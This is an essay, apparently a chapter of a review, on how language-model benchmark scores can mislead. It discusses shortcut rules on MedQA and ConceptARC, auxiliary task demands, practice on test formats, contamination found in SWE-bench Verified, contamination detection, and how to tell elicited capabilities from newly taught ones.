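In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 items from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical benchmark, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct for each item, and it was for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 items, with a prompt that encouraged them to reason step by step.

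All six models did worse on the altered items. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three got 18, 23 and 25 fewer right. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on both. They interpret the drop as showing that the models had been matching familiar patterns.

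The alteration probably removed a shortcut, since a model can no longer succeed by recognising the answer that usually goes with those symptoms. But it also changed the task. A test-taker who previously only had to see that one option was better than the other three now has to decide that all three remaining options are wrong, including the most tempting one. That takes more confidence, particularly when a question asks for the best next step and a second-best option is still on the list. A model could also know the medicine but be reluctant to choose "None of the other answers", just as a listener with good hearing may be reluctant to report a tone.

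Two additions to the experiment would help separate these explanations. One is to put "None of the other answers" on items where it is wrong and see how often models choose it. The other is to give both versions to doctors, since the study had no human participants. If doctors also lost a quarter of their marks, the drop would be evidence about the format more than about language models. The sample was small, at 68 items, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

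*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* compares models with physicians on a different set of medical items, mARC-QA, in which a familiar pattern seems to apply but doesn't. Physicians did much better than the models, including o1, an early reasoning model, so it is less likely that the models failed because the questions were impossible. However, the benchmark's designers wrote the items to exploit this weakness, so the size of the gap doesn't show how often models would make such mistakes with ordinary patients.

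### Right answers from unintended rules

In both medical studies, researchers had to infer from a model's answers how it had reached them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked the models to explain their answers. They tested the models on ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The set has 480 test grids, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below".

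Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) received each puzzle both as an image and as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. They had to give the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as *intended* if it used the concept the puzzle was about, *unintended* if it fitted the examples in some other way, or *incorrect* if it did not fit them. When four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

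In one puzzle, the solver should return the colour in the middle of a line of colours. A person wrote that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer for the test grid, but it doesn't use the colours' positions. It was possible only because the text version represents colours as numbers, which can be sorted. The puzzle's author had meant the numbers to be arbitrary labels.

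When given the tasks as text, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids. The proportion was similar for Gemini and about 19% for Claude. For people, who saw only images, it was about 7%, though the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the people's rules. So a correct grid from a model is weaker evidence that it has grasped the concept than a correct grid from a person.

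The models produced far fewer correct grids with images, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. The table shows how often each model gave the correct grid and how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. All the models could run Python code. The rule figures for text follow from the study's breakdown of correct and incorrect grids.

| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
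|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

As a measure of how well a model finds the intended concept, accuracy with text is 18 points too high for o3 and 14 points too high for Gemini, while accuracy with images is too low for all three models. To draw the right grid from an image, a model also has to identify the grid's size and the exact position of each coloured square. This is an auxiliary demand if the construct is abstract reasoning. The researchers found visual mistakes in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's.

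With text inputs, Claude's accuracy is close to the rate at which it gave intended rules only because two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Some of its correct grids came from unintended or incorrect rules, and about 30% of its incorrect grids came with an intended rule. Formatting may partly explain the second kind of error. In a run without Python, Claude's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers also accepted grids laid out in the wrong format.

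The researchers checked each stated rule against the grid that the model produced, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases. However, a model could still reach an answer one way and describe it in another. The rules also varied between attempts. On a sample of 48 test grids, each model's rule fell into the same group on all three runs only slightly more than half the time, although the overall proportion of rules in each group was steady. The study is therefore better evidence about how often models use unintended rules than about how a model solves a particular puzzle.

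It is also debatable whether an unintended rule is a fault. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect, and they accept that people given rows of digits might use them too, though nobody has tested this. Millière and Rathkopf warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that any method unlike a human one is not real competence. They argue that a method should be judged by whether it is robust and general. By that standard, Claude's sorting rule is poor because it would fail if someone coded the colours differently. A rule about individual squares that always gives the same result as a rule about objects would be harder to fault. To find out whether a rule does this, researchers can test it on more grids, using a newer version of the benchmark, discussed below.

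### Failing despite the capability

Developmental psychologists have long had to deal with auxiliary demands. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word. On a test that required speech, they would appear to know no words. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands also affect language models, and whether they affect weaker models more.

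Auxiliary demands are different from difficulty. Adding larger numbers is harder, but it is still arithmetic. Putting the same sum into a story also requires understanding the story. Removing that demand doesn't make the test more lenient, because the sum is no easier.

To study this, they tested the same knowledge in two ways and measured the gap. For grammar, they asked a model which of two sentences was more correct and had it reply with 1 or 2. They also checked directly whether the model gave a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". The direct method only requires the model to assign probabilities to text, which language models do anyway. They used the same contrast for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose from a list. In one of these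 problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

They tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, but not for problems like the one about the coat. The Pythia family of models often didn't show the pattern. When the researchers tested one model at ten points in its training, the less demanding method also revealed its abilities earlier.

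If this is right, a capability can seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size when only the ability to cope with the test is new. The models were small by present standards, and none had been further trained to follow instructions. A current model is unlikely to have trouble replying with 1 or 2, but other demands may well be beyond it, as reading grids from images was for the models in the ConceptARC study.

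The results also show that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Hu and Frank treat a list of options as the less demanding format because the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues object to the same list because it allows shortcuts. Both can be right, so an evaluator has a reason to offer options when the main concern is missing a capability, and to leave them out when it is crediting a capability the model lacks. Options don't always make the task easier, however. Hu and Frank mention another study in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately confusing.

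Millière and Rathkopf think that evaluators are too quick to infer incapacity from failure. They call this *auxiliary oversight*, the tendency to forget that a model may fail for reasons other than lacking the capability. They describe three kinds of cause. Besides auxiliary demands, a model may be unable to do enough computation, as when an evaluator limits how much it can write before answering. Or it may have a good method that another process inside it disrupts. Researchers have seen this in small models trained on modular addition, which works like a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. The models learned a general method, but for a while their memorised answers interfered with it and kept their test results low.

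Unequal conditions can cause the same mistake in comparisons with people. One study found that people handled complicated nested sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

Auxiliary oversight could be used to excuse any failure, since someone who believes that a model can reason could always blame the format. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions that limit this. The supposed demand must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the capability in question. Evaluators can test the first condition by removing the demand and seeing whether performance recovers. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which depends on how the evaluator has defined the construct.

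### What a drop on altered items shows

Researchers often test for shortcuts by changing items in ways that shouldn't matter to a capable system. For example, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic in 2024 by turning school mathematics problems into templates and generating new versions with different names and numbers. Models at the time tended to do worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark.

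A drop like this could mean that the original items had a shortcut, such as answers the model had memorised. The new items might also be harder, for example if they use larger numbers, or they might test something else. People who do school mathematics problems learn to expect every number to be there for a reason, so a problem with an irrelevant remark partly tests whether the solver will drop that expectation. That is worth knowing about a model, but it isn't the same as knowing whether it can do the mathematics.

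A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded average human performance on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees that abc changes to abd and has to change pqrs in the same way. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models similar problems with some letters of the alphabet out of order or replaced by symbols. People did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to make analogies and had depended on the familiar alphabet.

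Webb and his colleagues replied that the new problems require counting. To find the letter after *m* in an unfamiliar alphabet, the solver has to track positions in a list, and language models did this badly without a tool such as Python. On this view, the alteration added an auxiliary demand that is trivial for people who can see the list. Millière and Rathkopf find this explanation of the gap plausible. It is a good reply for the alphabet problems, but Lewis and Mitchell also altered other kinds of problem, including analogies between stories, where counting positions in an alphabet can't explain a drop. In most of these cases, people again coped better than the models.

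For more recent models, the closest evidence comes from Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC. Eight reasoning models averaged 54.39% on the original puzzles and 31.18% on the new ones. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so some models may have seen them in training. Mondorf and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the old counting puzzles, for instance, the answer was usually a separate bar, while in the new ones the solver has to draw the count as coloured stripes on top of the original grid. The models' ranking was similar on both sets, which one would expect if the new puzzles were harder for every model, but also if all the models had seen the old ones to about the same degree.

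Their other result comes from the new puzzles alone. Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of three, so an unintended rule has more chances to fail. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it seems to have a reliable method for some of them. For many others, its method works on only some of the grids.

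That fits a model with a partial or unintended rule, but occasional mistakes would also contribute. A model that used the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The researchers checked by hand that the examples in each puzzle were enough to determine its rule. They tested only models with published weights, not the strongest commercial ones.

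A further experiment suggests that too few examples were part of the problem, at least for a very small model that the researchers trained from scratch on these puzzles. The model solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when it had 24. Each added example can eliminate wrong rules that fit the others, so an item with more examples leaves less room for a shortcut.

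Altered items can also provide evidence in a model's favour. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. They gave five model set-ups plain-English descriptions of invented languages, with no examples. They designed the languages so that familiar patterns would often lead to the wrong output. Each set-up produced 50 outputs for each rule.

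Performance varied a lot, and some tasks were hard for every model. But every rule had at least one model that clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that these models must have represented something of what the instructions meant. They present this as initial results from part of a larger project and claim only that such abstraction exists, not that it is common or resembles human understanding.

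The argument is persuasive because a system relying only on surface patterns would be very unlikely to produce these outputs. A failure on the same tasks would have been much harder to interpret, because it could come from a shortcut that no longer works or from the difficulty of writing in an unfamiliar language. The successes don't settle most disputes about benchmarks, since a model that can follow the meaning of an instruction may still take a shortcut on a medical exam if one is available.

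## Training before the test: learned ability, practice and exposure to the answers

### Pigeons in front of a mirror

Researchers disagree about whether an animal that passes the mirror test recognises itself. The psychologist Gordon Gallup found that chimpanzees with long experience of mirrors could use one to find a mark on their bodies that they couldn't see directly. He interpreted this as evidence of a self-concept, and wrote in *Self recognition in primates* that thinking about oneself presupposes a sense of identity.

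In 1981, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner reported training pigeons to do the same thing. *On Pigeons and People* (Epstein, 1981) describes two separate kinds of training, which took 10 to 15 hours over ten days. With no mirror in the chamber, the birds got food for finding and pecking blue stick-on dots on parts of their bodies they could see. In other sessions, a blue dot flashed briefly on the wall, and a bird got food for facing a mirror, then turning to peck the place where the dot had been. The birds never had dots on their bodies during the mirror sessions.

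The researchers stuck a dot on each bird's breast and put a white bib around its neck. The dot was just visible below the bib when the bird stood fully upright, but the bib covered it if the bird lowered its head to look. With the mirror covered, none of the three birds pecked at the dot, so they apparently couldn't see or feel it. When the researchers uncovered the mirror, each bird approached it and within seconds began moving its head down towards the place on the bib that hid the dot. One continued for more than six minutes without any food.

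Epstein lists three possible conclusions: the mirror test may be a poor measure of self-concept, even in apes; pigeons may have a self-concept too; or "self-concept" may not be a useful scientific idea. He and his colleagues held the third view. In a paper whose tone Nautilus describes as mocking Gallup, they wrote that nobody should credit the pigeons with self-awareness.

The experiment shows that an animal can pass after training that nobody would call teaching it to recognise itself, so a pass is ambiguous unless we know the animal's history. It doesn't show that the chimpanzees passed in the same way. Epstein's assumption that they had picked up both skills before Gallup tested them is plausible, but he doesn't demonstrate it. Some evidence also suggests that skill with mirrors isn't enough. *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (2014) reports that monkeys and crows have failed the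 test even though they could use a mirror to find a hidden object. It also warns that an animal may fail only because it lacks one of the skills the test requires. On that view, training might supply a skill that the test requires but isn't meant to measure, instead of creating a shortcut.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced a set of animal-style tasks for AI agents, applied this lesson to machines. To interpret a test trial, researchers need to know the participant's previous training and its familiarity with the set-up. Most developers of language models don't publish their training data, so evaluators often have to work out a model's history from its results.

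### Four training histories

Suppose a model correctly answers B to a chemistry question. It may have learned chemistry from textbooks and articles. It may have already known some chemistry and then practised answering multiple-choice questions. It may have trained on nearly identical questions, or on this question along with its answer. The table shows where each kind of training, on its own, should improve a model's results.

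| Training history | Fresh items from the same benchmark | The same items in another format | Other tests of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General learning | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Practice on the format | Gain | Little or no gain | Gain if the format is the same |
| Similar items | Gain if they resemble the training items | Some gain | Little gain |
| The item itself | Little or no gain | Gain if the model recognises the item | Little or no gain |

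The pigeons had practised both halves of their test but had never taken it, so they are closest to the third row.

Evaluators often write fresh items to check for memorised answers. Judging by the table, fresh items do little to distinguish the other training histories, since any of the first three can produce a high score on them. A low score is also ambiguous because the fresh items, like the new ConceptARC puzzles, may be harder than the originals. Real models have usually had all four kinds of training in unknown amounts.

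### Practice on the format

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies what happens when developers use their knowledge of the tests during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers call this *training on the test task*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from training on the test's own items.

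They tested 56 base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers described accuracy with the equation

A = r + α max(0, log C − c) + δN + ε

where A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is the computation used in training. Below the point c, models only guess, and above it accuracy rises at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The number of interest is δ, the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

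The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, or *fine-tuning*, before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models, some of which had started at the level of random guessing, improved much more than the newer ones. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

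Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models simply had more practice. In one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The gap between them was much like the one between newer and older models, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned both groups.

In the other, they changed the format. ARC (grade-school science questions) and HellaSwag usually use *cloze* scoring. Like Hu and Frank's direct method, it checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without asking it to choose from a lettered list. With this scoring, newer models did no better than older ones. When they rewrote the same items as lettered multiple-choice questions, the newer models did much better than the older ones. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared with cloze scoring. If those models had memorised MMLU's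 answers, they would probably have kept at least some of their advantage in the other format.

Separate evidence suggests that knowledge and skill with a format develop at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at different tasks about the same facts. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact after 70,000 training steps, but needed 99,000 to answer multiple-choice questions. It could judge whether a stated fact was true only at a much later stage of training.

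This matters for claims about *emergence*, the sudden appearance of a capability at a certain model size. On MMLU, the older models began to do better than guessing at about 10²² arithmetic operations of training. After practice on 64,000 examples, this threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly 17 times less. Accuracy also rose more smoothly with computation, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 95% of the variation instead of 63%. The jump on MMLU remained under a measure that gives partial credit, although some researchers had attributed apparent emergence to all-or-nothing scoring. Much of what seemed to emerge was probably the ability to handle the test format, which fits Hu and Frank's results on auxiliary demands.

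The adjustment also changed the models' ranking. On GSM8K, they moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21.

The weak point is that fine-tuning can teach as well as even out practice. The older models may have learned some mathematics from the six hundred thousand practice problems. If so, the equal scores afterwards don't show that the models were equally good before. The MMLU result is less open to this objection. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, criticize the MMLU practice questions for being mostly reading comprehension, unlike the test. That difference is an advantage here, because reading comprehension is unlikely to have taught the older models much of the law or medicine that MMLU tests.

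Wang and Heckel also found that the result depends on the evaluator's choice of training data. They fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16%. Their alternative trains the model first on a single question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers. In this second stage, the model earns a reward whenever its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often. Since the training supplies only one correct answer, most of the improvement presumably comes from what the model could already do.

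They applied this to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and several versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points. When all the models had the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. Differences in how the published tests were run may explain some of the 27 points, but are unlikely to explain all of them. One family of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had trained on the output of a stronger model and may have learned something from it that the original model lacked.

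The method trains models on the test questions. To check whether this inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves.

The adjusted score matters to someone who plans to fine-tune a model before using it, but someone who will use the model as it is may prefer the original score.

### Training on similar items

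*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines a less obvious form, in which the training data contains *semantic duplicates* of test items. The paper defines a semantic duplicate as a training item worded differently from a test item but with the same underlying problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

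MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories, and MBPP of short programming tasks. Researchers split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on either exact or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
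| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact duplicates of MBPP items greatly raised scores on those items and barely raised scores on the rest, as one would expect if the model had memorised the answers. On MuSR, training on exact duplicates raised scores on unseen items just as much as on the duplicated ones. An evaluator who compared seen and unseen MuSR items would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the training data had not affected the score.

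The researchers call a gain *shallow generalisation* when it extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weaker. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, so that test may have been too hard to show any gain. For MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the score on the related benchmark by almost 12 points, which looks more like general learning. On a third benchmark, of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates brought little or no benefit.

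The fine-tuning examples also included worked solutions by a stronger model, so Olmo 3 may have learned how to approach such problems as well as what they look like. Topic alone doesn't explain the results, because fine-tuning on text that was similar to the MuSR items without duplicating them changed accuracy by less than three points.

To estimate the effect at a realistic rate, the researchers mixed four semantic duplicates of each chosen MuSR item into 10,000 ordinary training examples. They based that rate on how often they had found duplicates of MBPP items in Olmo 3's own training data. In all three models tested, accuracy on unseen items was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The largest developers also train on far more than 10,000 examples, so the size of the effect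 on their models is uncertain.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Exposure to test items is a bigger problem when the items are faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the code from before someone fixed it. The model then changes the code, and passes only if the new code succeeds on every test, none of which the model has seen. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark to remove bad ones. Developers then widely used it to report progress in programming.

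In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the task description, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

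The audited tasks were ones that were hard for o3, so the flaw rate across the whole benchmark may be much lower. Still, 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) were flawed, which is about 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%, roughly 3 points above the best published score at the time (80.9%).

OpenAI also found signs that models had knowledge the task descriptions didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter.

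OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short extract of the task's description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked questions, so another model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest cases.

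This is convincing evidence that all three models had been trained on at least some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points any of them gained as a result, because OpenAI published examples rather than a rate. Some of the knowledge may also have come from the projects' public code and release notes, and a model that can recall a project's release notes is useful to a programmer who works on it.

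When a faulty task's test requires a name the task never states, a correct solution is better evidence of exposure to the fix than of programming ability. A capable programmer who has never seen the fix will almost always fail such a test, while a weaker one who remembers it may pass.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it had found some milder contamination there too.

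### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a standard method. A program takes every 50-character stretch of a test item, starting a new stretch at each word, and calculates the proportion that also appears in the training data. It classifies the item as clean if the proportion is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious if it is in between.

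*LastingBench* (2025) points out that this method misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much standard filters miss by running several of them on semantic duplicates that they had already found in Olmo 3's training data. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates of items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. If a filter catches 6.5% of duplicates and has no false positives, a clean result reduces the odds that a particular duplicate is present by only 6.5%.

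The researchers' own search first used a program to find training items similar in meaning to benchmark items, then asked a language model whether each pair was a duplicate. Measured against their labels, the language model recognised at least 96% of fully equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. It missed more when one problem only contained the other, including 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces. Even so, the search found duplicates of every MBPP item and about 76% of the CodeForces items. It also found exact copies of about half of the logic-puzzle benchmark. Olmo's developers had used that benchmark to report results and have since corrected the problem.

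Some developers now combine several methods to check whether training data overlaps with test items. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplicate text and meaning. This check covers only the new training tasks, so the model may still have seen the test items in earlier training.

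Outsiders without the training data have to judge from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test items. They can check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the items' text, or compare its confidence on the original items with its confidence on similar new ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, given one seen and one unseen item, the better detectors picked out the seen one about 73% to 89% of the time in favourable cases, but in other cases most detectors did little better than chance.

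These error rates can also differ between model families. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors report how they calibrated the detector, how often it raises false alarms, and how long the benchmark had been public before the model's training data ended. That length of time matters because, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of new benchmarks quickly spread across websites and other datasets. A newer model may therefore have trained on a benchmark that was clean for an older one.

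### Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or teaches one

A model that does no better than guessing on a test may do well after a little fine-tuning. The fine-tuning may have brought out a capability the model already had (researchers call this *elicitation*), or it may have taught the model a new one. The difference matters when assessing a dangerous capability, because people with few resources might be able to bring out one the model already has.

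Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Both can start from the same low score and end at the same high one. They propose measuring how much information the model takes from the training examples. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The *excess description length* is

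EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average cost on new examples.

Two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, at 1 bit per answer, and finish at 0.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 93% for the correct answer. One improves abruptly after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, so its average excess is about 0.45 bits and its EDL is about 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model needed a hundredth of the information. If the answers were random, the EDL would be close to zero, because nothing a model could learn from them would help with new examples.

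*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level of performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out much of what a model can do. Its controlled experiments linked this pattern to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. A hundred parameters can store little new knowledge, but *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

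However, EDL alone doesn't prove whether training elicited an ability or taught it. A model can learn a simple new rule, such as always choosing the longest option, from a few examples, so teaching can also produce a low EDL. In one of Donoway and colleagues' theoretical examples, a single training example rules out many possible rules at once. Elicitation can produce a high EDL because the measure depends on the training method, and a badly chosen method may need many examples to bring out something the model already knows. There is also no agreed number of bits at which elicitation becomes teaching.

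Answer format also complicates the measurement. During the first few examples, a model may learn only to reply with a letter instead of a sentence. Its loss per answer then falls quickly even if it knows nothing about the subject. An evaluator can check for this by scoring only the replies in the correct format. If those are no better than guesses, the model has learned only the format.

Testing a model on a subject missing from its training examples can also help separate new knowledge from familiarity with the question format. If a model practises on history questions and then does much better on chemistry questions in the same format, it is very unlikely to have learned the chemistry from the practice. Had it practised on chemistry questions, it could have learned either the chemistry or the format. Signs of the knowledge before any fine-tuning are also useful evidence. For instance, a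 model that does well on chemistry with cloze scoring but fails when it has to choose a letter probably knew the chemistry already.

The most useful comparison would be with a similar model that had never trained on any chemistry. If the same fine-tuning raised both models' scores by the same amount, the fine-tuning examples would probably be responsible. If only the model with earlier chemistry training improved, that would be good evidence of elicitation, although earlier knowledge can also make new chemistry easier to learn. Testing both models on facts that weren't in the fine-tuning examples would help distinguish elicitation from easier learning.

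## Instructions, and what the test-taker takes the task to be

The GraphWalks benchmark tests whether a model can trace paths through a large network of points, or nodes. One of its problems used to read "Perform a BFS from node A with depth N." A BFS, or breadth-first search, finds the nodes one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, this wording was ambiguous. The correct answer was only the nodes exactly N steps away, but the instruction could also mean all nodes up to N steps away, and models interpreted it differently. Anthropic rewrote the instruction for its own tests.

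Suppose two nodes are one step from the start and three are two steps away. A model asked for the nodes at depth 2 may search the network perfectly but list all five, because it takes the instruction to mean every node up to two steps away. The scoring rule penalises extra nodes as well as missing ones, so it would give this answer 0.75 out of 1. The lost 0.25 would then reflect how the model read the instruction rather than how well it searches.

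A response is an attempt at the tested task only if the test-taker understood what the task was. Psychologists try to ensure this with instructions, practice trials and feedback. Evaluators of language models have often sent only the test item, then had to infer from the response how the model interpreted the task.

### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous", one clause is inside another. The inner verb, "interrupts", must agree with "boy", even though "daughters" is closer and "actors" comes first. Such sentences interest linguists because they involve *recursion*, in which a structure contains another structure of the same kind.

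As mentioned earlier, people seemed to handle these sentences better than language models did. In a 2021 study by Lakretz and colleagues, people began each session with 40 practice trials that covered every type of sentence in the test, using different words, and they received feedback after each trial. When Lakretz and colleagues tested language models the following year, the models received only the beginning of each sentence, with no instructions or examples. On the hardest type, the models did worse than chance. Both procedures were normal in their own fields, but they gave people preparation that the models didn't get.

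In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) also gave some preparation to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that had learned only to predict text. Before each test item, Lampinen put two or eight grammatical sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." None was of the hardest type, and they shared no nouns or verbs with the test. Lampinen then checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

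The table shows error rates for the inner verb when the noun it agrees with ("boy") is singular. The last column comes from Lampinen's reanalysis of the original data from 55 people.

| First noun ("actors") | Last noun ("daughters") | Model, no examples | Model, two examples | Model, eight examples | People, first encounter after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
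| Singular | Plural | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 32.7% |
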